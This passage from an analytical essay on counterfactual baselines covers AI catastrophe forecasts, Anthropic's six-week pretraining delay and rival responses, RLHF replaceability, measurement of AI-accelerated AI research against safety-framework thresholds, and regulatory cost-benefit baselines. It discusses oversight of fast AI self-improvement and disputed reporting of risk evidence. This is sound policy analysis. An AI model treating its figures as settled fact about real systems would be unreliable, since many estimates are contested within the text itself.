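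David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was more explicit. Transformer reports that he once put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 40–50% and now puts it at 5–8%, even if alignment research gets no further than it has today. That condition assumes less progress than if present efforts continued, so he can't have lowered his estimate because he expects a better response. He must now think that existing methods are better, or the problem easier, than he had supposed.

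The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their forecast less on the models than on the society around them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose large effects took decades because organisations and laws adapt slowly. They expect companies and regulators to use that time to control AI by familiar means such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and liability. Narayanan and Kapoor count a new rule prompted by an accident as part of the normal course of events, whereas Cotra would count it as a countermeasure.

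The remaining dispute is mostly about speed. Ordinary institutions have coped with technologies that took decades to spread, but a company with a superhuman AI researcher could set it to work on AI research the same day, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. If Lifland and his colleagues are right about 2027, institutions will have much less time than they would under Narayanan and Kapoor's default.

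### The climate scenario called business as usual

Climate scientists have already argued about what happens by default. For many years they used four standard pathways for greenhouse gases in the 21st century, the highest of which was RCP8.5. Its designers meant it to represent the upper end of what might happen without climate policy, but many researchers, officials and journalists called it "business as usual" and presented its consequences as what the world should expect.

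Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in a 2020 *Nature* comment, *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading*, that RCP8.5 should not be called "business as usual". They pointed out that reaching RCP8.5 would generally take a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Under the policies of the time, they expected about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They thought the label made cutting emissions look harder than it was and could encourage defeatism.

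Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy replied the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the pathway, and that RCP8.5 was still the best match up to mid-century under existing and announced policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended heavily on figures for land use, and that fossil fuel emissions were likely to fall well below the pathway. Part of the disagreement was about the time horizon, since a scenario that is implausible for 2100 can still be useful for 2050.

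In 2024 Ord said that "we are not at all on RCP 8.5". He credits human action with bringing emissions below what business as usual would have produced. He contrasts this with a second piece of good news, that scientists now think the climate is less likely to be extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide. Nobody lowered that risk, and people discovered that it had been lower all along. The fivefold growth in coal assumed in RCP8.5 suggests that some of the gap between that scenario and actual emissions is also a discovery of this kind. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecasters will tend to say that people heeded the warning and their critics will say that the warning was wrong, but both can be partly right.

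A milder version of the same confusion has happened with AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story of the next few years with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Many readers took the title as the date by which the group expected artificial general intelligence. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year when it published the scenario, but that its median forecasts were somewhat later. The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. For example, if the chance of arrival is 20% in 2027 and 10% in each of the next eight years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the total chance doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030.

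The climate case is a good reason to label AI scenarios carefully, but not to assume that the alarming ones are exaggerated. Fossil-fuel emissions fell below the high pathway, whereas AI progress has recently been faster than forecast. Lifland and colleagues estimate that by November 2026, AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. In the most aggressive of their model forecasts from less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

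## What one laboratory's pause or absence changes

Forecasts for the whole industry don't measure the effect of one company's restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that in his group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

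*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which Amodei called the delay "very substantial". He was comparing six weeks with the gaps between competitors. By his account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland was comparing when dangerous capabilities arrive with when they would have arrived without the delay. Both can be right, because six weeks may take away much of Anthropic's lead and hardly affect when somebody builds a dangerous system.

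### From six weeks to three days

If a 42-day delay moves the date by two or three days, developers make up about 94% of the lost time. The main reason is that Lifland assumes Anthropic delays the training run "while not stopping R&D". Its researchers keep looking for better training methods, and the January run will use whatever they have found since November. He thinks the model slightly understates the resulting delay.

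*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same mechanism in a related plan, under which companies would agree not to pretrain models beyond a certain level. Researchers would keep making discoveries that nobody was yet allowed to use, creating what the paper calls an overhang. A company that resumed training could use these discoveries to return quickly to a point close to its old path. In the meantime, the discoveries could leak or be stolen, which would help its rivals.

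During a delay, a company can also use the chips for experiments or for post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the date of the next pretraining run matters even less.

A shorter delay can have a larger effect if the company repeats it. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Lifland estimates that repeating this wait while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock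 (2026) ran the same group's forecasting model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that the effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) measures Anthropic's promises against stopping altogether. He imagines a car travelling at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, as an offer to slow to 50 km/h. After reading the second, he thought 85 km/h was closer.

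### When rivals respond

Dangerous capabilities arrive in the world when the first company reaches them. If Anthropic would get there on day *A* and its nearest rival on day *B*, and a pause changes these dates to *A′* and *B′*, the pause moves the first arrival by

$$\min(A', B') - \min(A, B)$$

Suppose, with invented dates, that Anthropic would arrive on day 300 and the rival on day 310. Suppose also that a training delay alone sets a company back four days, while stopping all its research for six weeks sets it back the full 42.

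| What happens | Anthropic | Rival | Change in first arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays training only | 304 | 310 | 4 days later |
| Both delay training only | 304 | 314 | 4 days later |
| Anthropic stops research, rival carries on | 342 | 310 | 10 days later |
| Both stop research | 342 | 352 | 42 days later |
| Anthropic stops research, rival speeds up by 15 days | 342 | 295 | 5 days earlier |

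Whether the rival follows makes no difference here if the leader continues research during the delay. If the leader stops research too, the first arrival could come anywhere from 42 days later to 5 days earlier, depending on how the rival responds. Nothing Anthropic did alone would have postponed the first arrival if the rival had been ahead from the start.

When one company pauses, a rival might speed up because it sees a chance to take the lead or to hire the paused company's staff. A rival might also slow down because it no longer faces pressure from the leader. Either response would be an effect of the pause, so the comparison has to include it.

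Competitors have spoken in favour of slowing down, though that is much easier than doing it. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits on pretraining, the plan that Larsen and colleagues analysed.

Governments could make a larger difference. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that such a rule, applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. If we treat both medians as averages, the direct effect of Anthropic's delay is about 2.5 days and the effect of the law is about 60 days. Anthropic's delay would then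 have as large an expected effect through politics as it has directly if it made the law just over four percentage points more likely. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little time to set up the rules.

Nobody knows whether the delay changes the chance of a law by four percentage points, or at all. But the calculation shows that an indirect effect could easily exceed the one Lifland modelled.

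### What Anthropic does with the time

The estimate of two to three days measures how much later the danger arrives, but not how much better prepared anyone will be. Anthropic says it delayed training mainly to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights. Better security also makes it harder for a rival to steal discoveries made during a delay.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier to projects such as alignment. In six weeks, 100 people do more than eleven person-years of work. The transfer also takes them away from making models more capable, which may slow Anthropic more than the training delay does.

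How much Anthropic gave up in the six weeks depends on the baseline, which is its earlier schedule. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on post-training anyway, in which case it gave up little. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public. That is a fair reason to believe the announcement, but outsiders can't inspect the schedule.

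Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants an international agreement as well as a pause. On Amodei's view, a six-week delay can count as useful progress, while on Lifland's it is valuable mostly for what it might lead to.

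### The argument for staying at the frontier

In the third row of the table, the pause delays the first arrival by only ten days but changes who arrives first. Anthropic has objected to pausing alone on these grounds, saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats this statement.

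In the July version of its safety framework, Anthropic argues that a pause would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and that responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The company says this situation has not yet arisen.

Its February risk report lists what the world would lose. Anthropic divides the benefits of its operating as a frontier company into three kinds:

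- It can favour especially beneficial uses of AI. It gives non-profit organisations discounts of 70–75%, and more than 10,000 scientists used its connectors to the scientific literature in a period of 28 days.
- It can make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy. Its examples include methods for training and auditing models, protections against misuse, and the safety framework, which it was the first company to adopt.
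- It can inform the public and governments. It publishes the dangerous capabilities it finds in its models, and it supported SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI that passed.

The second benefit depends on other companies adopting the practices, but Anthropic says the third does not. The company also says there are limits to what it would do to preserve its position. It considered the risks low at the time, and says the argument may have to rely more on the list if they rise.

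These arguments use three different comparison worlds. In the safety framework, Anthropic pauses while others continue. In the risk report, the company still exists but has fallen behind. Amodei claims that the company can reduce overall risk compared with a world in which it didn't exist. A company that pauses keeps its staff and existing models, so it could go on doing safety research for some time, though the research would become less relevant as rivals moved ahead. If Anthropic had never existed, its people and money would have gone somewhere else.

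The effect of Anthropic's absence depends heavily on where its staff and investors would have gone. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and if they had stayed there, OpenAI might have been both faster and more careful. Google and Amazon, two of Anthropic's largest investors, build their own models and might have spent the money on those. In that case the race would have been about as fast without Anthropic. But some of the staff and investors might never have entered the field, and OpenAI would have had one fewer serious competitor. Amodei's claim holds only if Anthropic's example and research reduce risk by more than this extra competition increases it.

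Amodei says that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices with more force, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The risk report likewise calls acceleration a caveat that is difficult to analyse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence induces others to race too. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the example is less powerful.

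Amodei says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is believable, and a company could use it without leading the race, although it would have to be attractive enough to win the candidates.

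A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put numbers to the other half of the case. Suppose that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if anybody else does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. How bad depends on two quantities that the commenter left out. If Anthropic has probability *q* of arriving first when it stays in the race, and its presence hurries everyone enough to lower the chance of success by *c*, staying changes that chance by

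$$0.2q - c$$

If *q* is one third and there is no hurrying, staying raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. If competition from Anthropic lowers everyone's chance by seven points, that gain disappears. So a person can accept that Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals and still conclude that its presence makes things worse.

Amodei says that his strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he warned that not building the technology might leave it in their hands. His argument therefore depends partly on setting an example and partly on who would otherwise lead. American competitors can learn from an example, but it is much less clear that an authoritarian government would.

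### Who else would have trained models on human feedback

Safety researchers have had a similar argument about one of their own inventions, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano led the work on an influential 2017 paper about RLHF, and Amodei was a co-author. They hoped the method would be a first step towards making AI systems do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose success brought a lot of money and attention to AI.

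Critics concluded that safety researchers had sped up the race they were worried about by developing RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano replied that researchers needed to try this simple method before they could make progress on harder alignment problems, and that many of the more ambitious proposals use the same ingredients. He also thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more later, but thought somebody else would almost certainly have developed it by then.

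Christiano also thought that holding the method back would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated what language models could do, and progress would have been more abrupt when they found out. The same mechanism shrinks Anthropic's six weeks to a few days, though here he uses it to argue that restraint would have done little good.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He attributed much more of ChatGPT's success to RLHF than Christiano did, and thought the resulting investment had done serious harm. Christiano replied that such estimates needed a huge correction for replaceability. He suggested asking instead how much investment had been brought forward, and by how long.

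How much sooner a method arrived is a better question than whether it was replaceable, since someone else would almost always have developed it eventually. Suppose that others would have made a chatbot as successful as ChatGPT nine months later. In that case, the safety researchers brought the boom forward by nine months and caused some, but not all, of the investment that followed.

The history partly supports both men. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had trained agents on human ratings by 2008, so the basic idea didn't depend on Christiano's team. But OpenAI researchers interested in safety did much of the early work of applying it to language models, and for several years few others seemed eager to do so. I would give Christiano's argument more weight for the years after 2022, when every large developer had a commercial reason to want the method.

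The same correction applies to the benefits. If others would have developed RLHF nine months later, alignment researchers gained only nine months' extra use of it. Christiano can reply that a head start is worth more to safety research, because some of that work has to happen in sequence and can't be sped up later. This is plausible, but the case for RLHF then depends on what researchers did with those months.

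### When replaceability holds

The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is strongest when the number of places is fixed and somebody equally able is waiting to fill each one. If a company has one vacancy and two similar applicants, the work gets done whichever of them takes the job. A new AI company, however, usually adds a place. It raises money, trains people and gives its competitors another reason to hurry. Some of this, but not all, would happen without the company, so the effect of its absence depends on how much of its contribution others would replace, and how soon.

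Anthropic's argument is vulnerable to a different mistake, applying replaceability only to the harms. If somebody else would have built equally dangerous models, somebody else might also have done some of the safety research. The risk report lists sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside a neural network, among Anthropic's contributions. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, working independently, published similar results in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's first major paper on them. Anthropic applied the method to much larger models, so it still deserves part of the credit, but safety research would lose less from Anthropic's absence than the full list of its achievements suggests.

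Every competitor can make the same argument. Suppose three companies are equally careful, and each has a 70% chance of managing superintelligence well. If each believes that its own chance is 80% and the others' is 60%, all three will stay in the race because they think it serves the public good, and each will have overestimated itself. A developer with no safety programme could also claim to do no harm if its replacement would be just as bad. The reasoning assumes that everyone else's conduct is fixed, as in the example of the three identical developers who each add little risk.

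Anthropic needs to show something more specific, that it is better than whoever would replace it by enough to make up for the extra competition. People outside the company can look for evidence of this:

- **Copying.** At least a dozen organisations published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. But the British government had also asked leading developers for safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so some of them might have done so anyway. Documents or interviews showing why each company acted would be stronger evidence than the order of publication.
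- **Staff and investors.** Anthropic could ask its employees which other offers they had, and its investors what they would otherwise have funded. People don't always know what they would have done, but a rival's written job offer is fairly good evidence.
- **Rivals' timing.** If competitors regularly bring releases forward when Anthropic announces a model, its presence is speeding up the race. Internal schedules would show this much better than launch dates.

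The training delay may provide some evidence of the third kind. If, by the end of January, Anthropic's competitors postpone training and cite its example as a reason, that will support Amodei's account of how the industry improves. If they speed up to take advantage of the delay, that will strengthen the case against pausing alone. If they keep to their schedules, that would suggest Anthropic has less influence on the race, in either direction, than its admirers and critics suppose.

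## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies can also hurry one another along by using their own models to build better ones. In its safety framework, Anthropic treats a large enough acceleration of AI research as a danger in itself, because every other threat on its list could then develop very quickly. The framework therefore has a threshold for automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. It also reaches it if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

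- Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect, and also at double the fastest extended rate it has observed, without significant AI contributions to AI R&D. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automating research or engineering, and not from more staff, more computing power or generally higher productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

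Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. Anthropic's example is a baseline year in which computing power grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, a 9-fold gain altogether. Two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9, so the doubled rate is an 81-fold gain in a single year. If the baseline gain is $G_0$ and the actual gain is $G$, the ratio of the two rates is

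$$\frac{\ln G}{\ln G_0}$$

An 18-fold gain is twice as large as a 9-fold gain, but the rate is only about 1.3 times as high.

Anthropic can look up its fastest past rate, but that rate dates from when it had fewer people and fewer chips. The expected rate can allow for those changes. For instance, if growth in computing power alone would now raise a year's gain from 9-fold to 12-fold, doubling the rate would mean a 144-fold gain in a year. But nobody can observe the expected rate, because it is the rate Anthropic would reach today if its researchers worked without AI.

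### Trials with and without AI

A trial can partly recreate a world without AI by forbidding people to use it. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by about 20%. Fortune reported that the result surprised the researchers too.

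The first trial's result is now out of date because the tools have improved a lot. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because it could no longer find a fair control group.

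More and more developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had told him to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

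For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to 2 hours each and doesn't help with the rest, reducing the total from 100 hours to 60. If he submits only the five tasks on which AI doesn't help, the trial finds no effect. In the biology trials, a few people in the control group used AI when they shouldn't have, but here the people and tasks that would show the largest effect never enter the trial. The bias also grows as AI improves, because working without it becomes more unpleasant.

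METR has considered paying more for shorter trials, or setting the tasks itself. It could also ask some developers to give up AI for the whole trial, which would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the rules but would make recruitment even harder.

Questionnaires avoid the recruitment problem, but the 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust them. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the typical respondent said AI had made their work 3 times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. For March 2025, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's trial measured a slowdown at about that time, although in different people.

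### From code to progress

Even a perfect trial of programmers would measure output per person, while Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast AI itself improves. Research speed, meaning how quickly a team gets from a question to a usable finding, falls between these two measures. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

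Suppose a research project used to take 10 days: 3 to write code, 3 to decide what to try and interpret the results, and 4 to wait while the chips ran the experiments. If AI makes the coding 8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the project takes about 7.4 days, so research is 1.36 times as fast. Suppose also that faster research speeds up only algorithmic progress, while computing power still grows 3-fold a year. In Anthropic's example, the yearly gain from algorithms rises from 3-fold to about 4.4-fold, and the total gain from 9-fold to about 13-fold. This makes overall progress only 1.18 times as fast.

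If computing power kept growing at the same pace, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year to bring the combined improvement to 81-fold. So algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast to double the overall rate.

The example is deliberately strict, because extra code can't make up for a shortage of chips or ideas. Thomas Kwa of METR made a more generous calculation in July 2026. He used a standard economic formula in which each input can partly replace the other. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce 8 times as much code, their total output rises by

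$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

Kwa then allowed for the computing power that research also needs, which reduced the estimated R&D gain to about 1.77 times. This estimate assumes that each new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for their tasks. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long for the same job, roughly the middle of that range, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and the same calculation gives an R&D gain of about 1.5 times. Some of Kwa's colleagues also thought he relied too heavily on a single measure.

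Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 show a similar gap. Staff estimated that the model made them about 4 times as productive, though METR advises treating that estimate with great caution. But Anthropic judged that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall rate of progress. Both could be true, because much of the help was with engineering rather than with deciding what to investigate.

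### Anthropic's assessments and METR's reviews

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were not close to fully automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR reviewed this part of the report in May and thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five people at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly gave the lower answer, but Anthropic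 counted that person as having done so. Anthropic also stated in the questionnaire that it was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached the company's next safety level.

METR's more basic objection was that the survey asked about replacing researchers, although AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing them. Progress could become much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

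By August the margin was much smaller. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) reports that the company was less confident than before because its best internal tests were no longer keeping up with its models.

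The unpublished version of the August report was even less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That is fair, since an estimate this uncertain can't distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk had been low, but says the models might already have crossed the threshold.

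### Twice as fast as when?

METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

The main public measurement is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, for Anthropic's models, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.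 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

The baseline changed as the news spread. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was working about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That puts the baseline in November 2025, after the faster period had begun.

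Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the rule as a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's estimate of roughly double supports her on that comparison. But the policy also requires progress to be double the rate expected without AI, and METR's own figures make that harder to reach. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, so the actual rate is only about 1.7 times the expected rate. With the same 80% share, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as before to be double the expected rate, which is near the top of METR's confidence interval. Anthropic said in its filing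 to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which seems reasonable given how close these numbers are.

How much of a speedup is due to AI is also open to dispute. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time that companies started training models to reason at length before answering. AI agents were then too weak to do much research, so the pace of progress can nearly double for other reasons. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that this acceleration appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks whether the same training methods had taken longer to produce gains there.

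METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025 but thinks AI is the main cause now. Later data may support this. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from the public models alone could fit a one-off jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models show the faster pace has continued. A continued faster pace makes a one-off jump less likely but doesn't identify the cause. METR's evidence about the cause is mostly in the part that Anthropic redacted.

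### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of trend, the fall in its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the figures to support his proposal for common limits based partly on loss. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

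Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown instead. These are formulas, fitted to earlier models, that predict how the loss falls as developers use more computing power, *C*:

$$L(C) = L_{\min} + aC^{-b}$$

Here $L_{\min}$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes, and *a* and *b* are constants. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the removable part by a fifth. Starting from 1.00, it falls to 0.80, then 0.64, then about 0.51. Each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last and reduces the loss by less. A straight line through past results therefore predicts more progress than a scaling law with steadily growing computing power, and OpenAI's recent models beat both forecasts.

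| Comparison line | What it holds fixed | What the gap includes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend from 2022 through 2025 | The old yearly fall in loss | Extra computing power, better data and better methods, from people or AI |
| A scaling law | The old methods and data | Better methods and data, from people or AI |
| OpenAI today without AI's help | Everything except that help | AI's contribution |

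Nobody has data for the bottom row. The scaling law comes closer than the old trend because it can account for computing power, but it doesn't distinguish better methods discovered by people from those discovered by models.

A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests an explanation for the faster trend that doesn't involve help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have applied the delayed research together with computing power it had been unable to use. If so, the old trend is an unusually slow baseline, and the new one is partly catch-up.

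The size of the fall makes this harder to believe as the whole explanation, but doesn't rule it out. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Two years of delayed progress at the old rate would account for only 0.044 of that. But if OpenAI's difficulties had lowered the old rate, two normal years would account for more.

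Loss also leaves out part of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. An advance in reinforcement learning would therefore not appear in the curve, even if AI had discovered it. Conversely, OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while two broader indices of capability don't, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

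Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. This wait could provide a small control group, since the company could compare its researchers' work during the wait with their work just afterwards. Two weeks is too short to show a change in the rate of progress, but it may be long enough to show whether experiments finish sooner with the new model. Because the researchers would still have the previous model during the wait, the comparison would measure what the newest model adds to the last one, not what AI adds to research as a whole.

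## Counting the costs and benefits of AI regulation

A government weighing an AI law can't observe the world without that law, just as Anthropic can't observe how fast its researchers would work without AI. But governments have written rules for describing that world. Before adopting a major regulation, many of them publish a cost-benefit analysis, which estimates how much better or worse off people would be with the regulation than without it. The analysts have to decide what to assume would happen without the regulation before they can estimate its costs or benefits.

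### What governments ask of their analysts

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal regulations, sets the rules for choosing a baseline. Its *Circular A-4* (2003) says the baseline should be "the best assessment of the way the world would look absent the proposed action". If several baselines are reasonable and the choice makes a large difference, agencies should consider using more than one. The November 2023 revision of *Circular A-4* asked for "an analytically reasonable forecast of the way the world would look" without the rule, including expected changes. Hay and Xie (2023) compared a draft of the revision with the old text and found that both encouraged agencies to forecast a world with no action.

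The revision didn't last. An executive order published by the White House (2025) told OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which OMB did in February 2025. The basic definition hardly changed in either direction, but the 2023 text was more explicit about several problems that arise with AI:

- If a harm is getting worse, the baseline should get worse too.
- The first regulation under a new statute should generally be compared with a world without the statute.
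- An action that delays or reverses a recent rule should be compared mainly with that rule as originally issued.
- Analysts may compare costs with benefits only if they have measured both from the same baseline.

Whether the baseline includes expected growth in a harm can greatly change the estimated benefit of a rule. Suppose automated systems wrongly refuse 100 loans this year and the number grows by half every year. Three years from now, a rule that prevents half the refusals would prevent 50 a year if the baseline stays at 100, but about 169 if it includes the growth.

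The European Commission calls a baseline that includes such trends "dynamic". Its older *Impact Assessment Guidelines* put the idea as a question: "How would the problem evolve if the current EU approach were to continue?" British guidance from the Regulatory Policy Committee (2020) also covers what businesses would do voluntarily.

Agencies don't always follow such instructions well. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, scored the analyses of 72 American rules from 2008 to 2010 on how they handled the baseline. The average score was 2.4 out of 5, and 19 analyses scored 0 or 1.

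### Where 31 billion euros came from

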